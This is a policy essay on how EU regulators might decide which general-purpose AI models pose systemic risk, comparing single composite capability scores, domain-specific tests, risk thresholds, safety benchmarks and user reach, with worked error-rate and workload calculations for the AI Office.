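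Which model is ahead also depends on the choice of tests. Meta's table has 16 results for both LLaMA-3.1-405B and GPT-4o. LLaMA-3.1-405B leads on nine, including one test of tool use where it is 8 points ahead. It trails on the other seven, which include the tests that make up the composite score (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HumanEval and mathematics). An average of the table's tests of tool use and long documents would put it ahead of GPT-4o. Meta chose the tests, so the nine-to-seven count isn't neutral, but it shows that "match or exceed" means little until someone specifies which capabilities to compare.

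### The case for one measure

Hobbhahn and colleagues make the fullest case for a single capability score. They call it one of the most practical ways to assess high-impact capabilities, and they propose it only for that purpose. One of them, Joaquin Vanschoren, also wrote *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), which argues for testing harmful behaviour directly. The two approaches, a single score and direct testing, are therefore less opposed than they may seem.

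Predictability is one attraction of a single measure, but it depends on clear and stable rules rather than on the number of measures. A provider could work out its status from six published cut-offs, just as it could from one formula and threshold. Defenders of a single measure can reply that six tests need six sets of instructions and regular updates. This argument favours compute more than a composite score, because each benchmark in a composite needs the same upkeep.

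A composite score is cheap because developers typically run such benchmarks anyway, as Hobbhahn and colleagues point out. But once a provider has run the four benchmarks, reporting the results separately costs nothing more. The saving comes from leaving out tests that need specialists, such as biologists or security experts. Vanschoren accepts that cost is a significant barrier to the adoption of extensive safety testing, so it is some reason to avoid a long list of domain tests.

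The scientific argument for using one measure is that abilities are correlated, so a model's rank on one set of benchmarks should largely carry over to another. Hobbhahn and colleagues support this with a 2024 study by Salaudeen and Hardt, which found that models kept the same ranking on a data set designed to contrast with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures. That study tested image classifiers, which all do one job, so it is weak evidence about language models, which do many. The analyses of language model benchmarks are better evidence. They find that one dimension accounts for much of the variation in scores, though it is much less informative about models close together at the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues also concede that coding benchmarks would not be effective for assessing biological capabilities, so a regulator mainly worried about biological weapons could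 accept their argument about correlation and still want a biology test.

A single number might also lead to fewer legal disputes. With several measures, a provider can contest each result and the way the regulator combined them. Critics can answer that a single number only moves the dispute to the choice of benchmarks and weights, and the different GPQA figures for LLaMA-3.1-405B show that even the benchmark scores can be disputed. Still, the regulator can settle the benchmarks and weights once for everyone, whereas with an overall assessment the weights can be disputed again in every case. This is probably the best argument for a single measure, but a regulator could also fix the rule for combining several measures in advance.

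### The case for several measures

Burden and colleagues test four domains because the Act requires a general-purpose model to perform a wide range of tasks. An average can't distinguish a specialist from an all-rounder without a minimum score in each area, which weakens the objection that an average over a broad set of tasks also covers a wide range. A stronger objection is that the Act uses "wide range" to define a general-purpose model, not high-impact capabilities. The definition of high-impact capabilities does use the plural "capabilities", but that is a weak basis for requiring several separate scores.

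Recital 111 of the EU AI Act gives firmer support. It calls for benchmarks and indicators of capability to supplement the compute threshold, and says that thresholds could take into account how many users a model may affect. The Joint Research Centre says its six reports offer a "multi-dimensional perspective" on compute, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risk. But these are mostly different kinds of evidence, and a law could use all of them and still have only one score for capability.

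Another argument for using several measures is that totals hide uneven profiles. This made little difference to whether the 15 language models that Burden and colleagues compared counted as general-purpose, though none of them was a real specialist. Totals hide more when a regulator compares two strong models. In Meta's table, GPT-4o leads LLaMA-3.1-405B by only 2 to 3 points in science and mathematics but trails it by 8 in tool use. A company building an agent might reasonably care more about the gap in tool use.

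The argument that bears most directly on systemic risk is that harm depends on particular abilities. Vanschoren warns that a model below the frontier on general benchmarks may still be able to help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. It is plausible that, among models trained in similar ways, the most capable overall are usually also the most capable in chemistry and hacking, so a general score would catch most of the dangerous ones. This is less plausible for a model that someone has fine-tuned on one dangerous subject. Even when a general score catches the right model, it doesn't show which safeguards the model needs.

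### How combining tests shifts the errors

More tests create more opportunities for error, and the rule for combining them determines which errors become common. Suppose a regulator runs one test for each of six dangerous abilities, and each test wrongly flags 5% of the models that lack the ability. If a single flag is enough to trigger extra duties, and the errors are independent, then the chance that a harmless model gets at least one flag is

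1 − 0.95^6 = 0.26, or 26%.

Requiring all six flags brings this close to zero, but then the regulator misses many dangerous models. The next table assumes that each test catches 90% of the models that have the ability.

| Flags required | False alarm for a harmless model | Miss for a model with all six abilities | Miss for a model with only one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 26% | Under 0.01% | 8% |
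| At least two | 3% | Under 0.01% | 79% |
| At least three | 0.2% | 0.1% | 98% |
| All six | Almost 0% | 47% | Almost 100% |

Requiring two of the six tests to flag a model appears to work very well if dangerous models are dangerous in every way. It works badly if a model has only one dangerous ability, because the regulator then catches it only if one of the other five tests also gives a false alarm. Averaging the six scores has a similar weakness, because the other five dilute the score for the dangerous ability. If the scores are normally distributed and the regulator sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless models exceed it, averaging misses about 67% of models with a single dangerous ability.

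The right rule therefore depends on the legal question. General-purpose status is about breadth, so it makes sense to count the domains in which a model passes, or to average its scores across them. A weapons risk can come from one ability, so one flagged ability should be enough to trigger at least a closer look.

A regulator can reduce the 26% joint false alarm rate by making each test stricter. If each test wrongly flagged only 0.85% of harmless models, the joint rate would fall to 5%. But with normally distributed scores, each test would then miss about 30% of the models that have the ability, instead of 10%. A better option is to repeat any test that flags a model, using new items, and count the flag only if the second test also flags it. The joint false alarm rate then falls to about 1.5%, and the rule misses about 19% of models with one dangerous ability. Both error rates are lower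 than with stricter tests because retesting adds evidence. Most models need no second test.

These figures all depend on the tests making independent errors. If all six tests were always wrong about the same harmless models, the joint rate would stay at 5%. Misses can also occur together, since a token limit that cut off a reasoning model before it answered could make it fail all six tests. Repeating the tests under the same limit wouldn't help.

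### Thresholds for particular dangers

Leading developers already set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. In cybersecurity, the Critical level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

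A model can reach different capability levels in different fields. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in that field. It limited access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

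These decisions are more useful than a composite score for choosing safeguards, because a company can't tell from a high score whether to restrict help with hacking or with chemistry. But they are hard to compare, because each company wrote its own definitions and judged its own model, and terms such as "meaningful help" are open to interpretation. A regulator who adopted domain thresholds would need common definitions and a way to check the results.

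Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss where such thresholds should come from. They distinguish between three types:

- A compute threshold uses a crude but early proxy for risk, so it should serve only as an initial filter.
- A capability threshold uses a better proxy and could be the main trigger for extra safety measures.
- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. It is the ideal trigger in theory, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for it.

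Other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds for AI mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. One would first set an acceptable level of risk, then map out how an attack might happen, and then work out how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded that level.

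An invented example shows how this would work and why it is difficult. Suppose a regulator accepts an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a certain attack. It believes that there is a 10% chance each year that someone will attempt the attack, and that an attempt without AI succeeds 1% of the time. If s is the success rate with AI, and AI doesn't change how often people try, the condition is

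10% × (s − 1%) ≤ 0.1%, so s ≤ 2%.

The capability threshold is therefore a doubling of the attacker's success rate, from 1% to 2%. If the chance of an attempt is instead 1% a year, the limit on s rises to 11%. Changing this guess about attackers moves the threshold more than any test of the model could. The 2% limit would also be very hard to check, because a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the doubling reliably.

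Koessler and colleagues admit that estimating AI risk is extremely hard and that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They still think it is worth doing, partly because it limits motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and they consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set that level. This seems right, because the public can at least debate a stated limit of 0.1 percentage points, whereas a benchmark score of 0.99 has no obvious connection to harm.

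### Safety benchmarks and reach

Safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour or for abilities that could cause serious harm. Vanschoren proposes combining them with general capability scores in a "dual-trigger" framework. He reviews tests for the four main systemic risks in the third draft of the EU's code of practice.

| Risk | Example of a test | Vanschoren's view of the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
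| Cyber offence | Meta's CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity evaluations | Quite mature |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tests of whether a model could help develop biological or chemical weapons | Several efforts under way |
| Harmful manipulation | MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to send money | Early |
| Loss of control | The length of task an AI agent can complete half the time | Early |

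The last two examples are only loosely connected to the risks. An AI that persuades another AI may not persuade a person. The length of task an agent can complete measures general capability, and an agent that can complete long tasks may still be controllable. Vanschoren also notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a test of resistance to prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal help. If so, a regulator can't use the 10% mark to single out the few models that pose systemic risk.

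The dual trigger's wording does not specify whether a model needs both high capability and harmful behaviour, or only one of them. Requiring both would exempt a very capable model that refuses harmful requests. This is hard to reconcile with Article 51, under which high-impact capabilities alone are sufficient. Requiring only one would fit Vanschoren's concern about weaker models, but it would produce more false alarms.

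Refusals are also poor protection when anyone can download the model. Meta added safety training to LLaMA-3.1-405B and then published its parameters, so others can retrain it to stop refusing. A regulator would need to test such a model with its refusals removed, so the test would again measure capability.

Reach is even less suited to a combined score. Röttger and colleagues define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model through a chat window or a programming interface. They reject downloads and online mentions as substitutes because these don't show how many people use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

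Röttger and colleagues would instead have every large service that offers a model report its monthly users, and have the authority add up the figures. This matters for a model like LLaMA-3.1-405B, which many companies can host. One of those companies might count a popular app with two million users as a single customer, so the app's operator would also report its users. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

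The main difficulty, once users are counted, is deciding which obligations should apply. Röttger and colleagues are concerned mostly with bias, but some of the code's commitments, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, do little to reduce a chatbot's bias. They think most of the other commitments are general enough to apply, for example by adding tests for bias to the required risk reports. They also warn that classifying models by reach could dilute the focus on frontier risks and strain the regulator, which would need expertise in both. Using reach to decide how thoroughly a provider must test for bias would make more sense than adding user numbers to a capability score.

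### Compute as a screen, then capability and domain tests

The proposals fit together better as stages than as rivals. Koessler and colleagues would start with compute and use capability thresholds as the main trigger. Vanschoren would start with a cheap set of general benchmarks and reserve the expensive safety tests for models that score high enough or that companies will use in sensitive fields, such as medical diagnosis. A combined design could have three stages:

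1. Compute identifies most of the models that need attention, before anyone can test them.
2. Capability scores confirm or rebut the presumption, and bring in efficient models that the compute screen missed.
3. Domain tests determine which risks the provider must address most thoroughly.

The second stage has to be able to exempt models above 10^25 FLOP and include models below it. Meta could use this stage to show that LLaMA-3.1-405B no longer matches the frontier. Testing only models above 10^25 FLOP would miss efficient ones such as DeepSeek-V3, so developers of some models below that figure would also have to submit results from inexpensive benchmarks.

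A general screen still misses specialized models. Vanschoren tries to catch them by adding quick tests for manipulation and loss of control to his first stage, but he leaves tests for weapons and cyberattacks to the second. A mediocre general model with unusual skill in chemistry could therefore pass the first stage and never be tested on chemistry, unless its provider intended it for a high-risk field. His choice is odd because he describes the tests for manipulation and loss of control as still early in their development and those for cybersecurity as quite mature. It would be safer to include a short test for each of the four risks in the first stage.

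EU law also limits what the stages can do. Under Article 51, the Commission can't require a model to fail a domain test before it counts as posing systemic risk. A reassuring result on a chemistry test also doesn't remove any of the basic duties, because Article 55 imposes the same ones on every provider of a model classified as posing systemic risk. But the amount of work each duty involves can vary. Koessler and colleagues point to Article 56, under which risk management measures should be proportionate to the risks and take their severity and probability into account. A provider whose model showed little capability on several well-designed chemistry tests could reasonably do less about chemical weapons and more about cyberattacks.

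This division of labour uses each measure for a purpose it suits reasonably well. Its weak point is the second stage, because a provider contesting its classification has to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and a low capability score is only indirect evidence of that. The Commission could help without amending the Act by stating in its guidelines how much weight it will give such scores.

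### What the AI Office has the staff to do

The AI Office can now carry out some of these tests itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official put the Office's total staff at 145, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget.

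Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested that the Office could start with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible incident has occurred.

A rough calculation shows how the combination rule affects the workload of a team this size. Working 220 days a year each, 38 people have a total of 8,360 working days. Suppose that 50 models pass the screen, that five of them have one dangerous ability each, and that a full investigation takes 160 working days (four people for eight weeks). With the error rates used earlier, a rule under which any one of six tests triggers an investigation would flag about 12 harmless models and four or five dangerous ones. Investigating them all would take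 about 2,600 working days, or nearly a third of the team's year.

If the Office first repeated each test that flagged a model, it would investigate about five models, at most one of them harmless in a typical year. Even if each repeated test took three days, the total would be about 800 days. But the Office would miss about one of the five dangerous models on average, instead of 0.4. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm could be. For biological weapons, the Office should probably investigate after the first flag.

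Providers will have to do most of the routine testing under any rule. Vanschoren suggests shared testing infrastructure and open-source safety benchmarks to reduce the cost for smaller companies. The AI Office could also use the same software to rerun a sample of the providers' tests, and focus on scores near a threshold and on tests where providers have a reason to score low.
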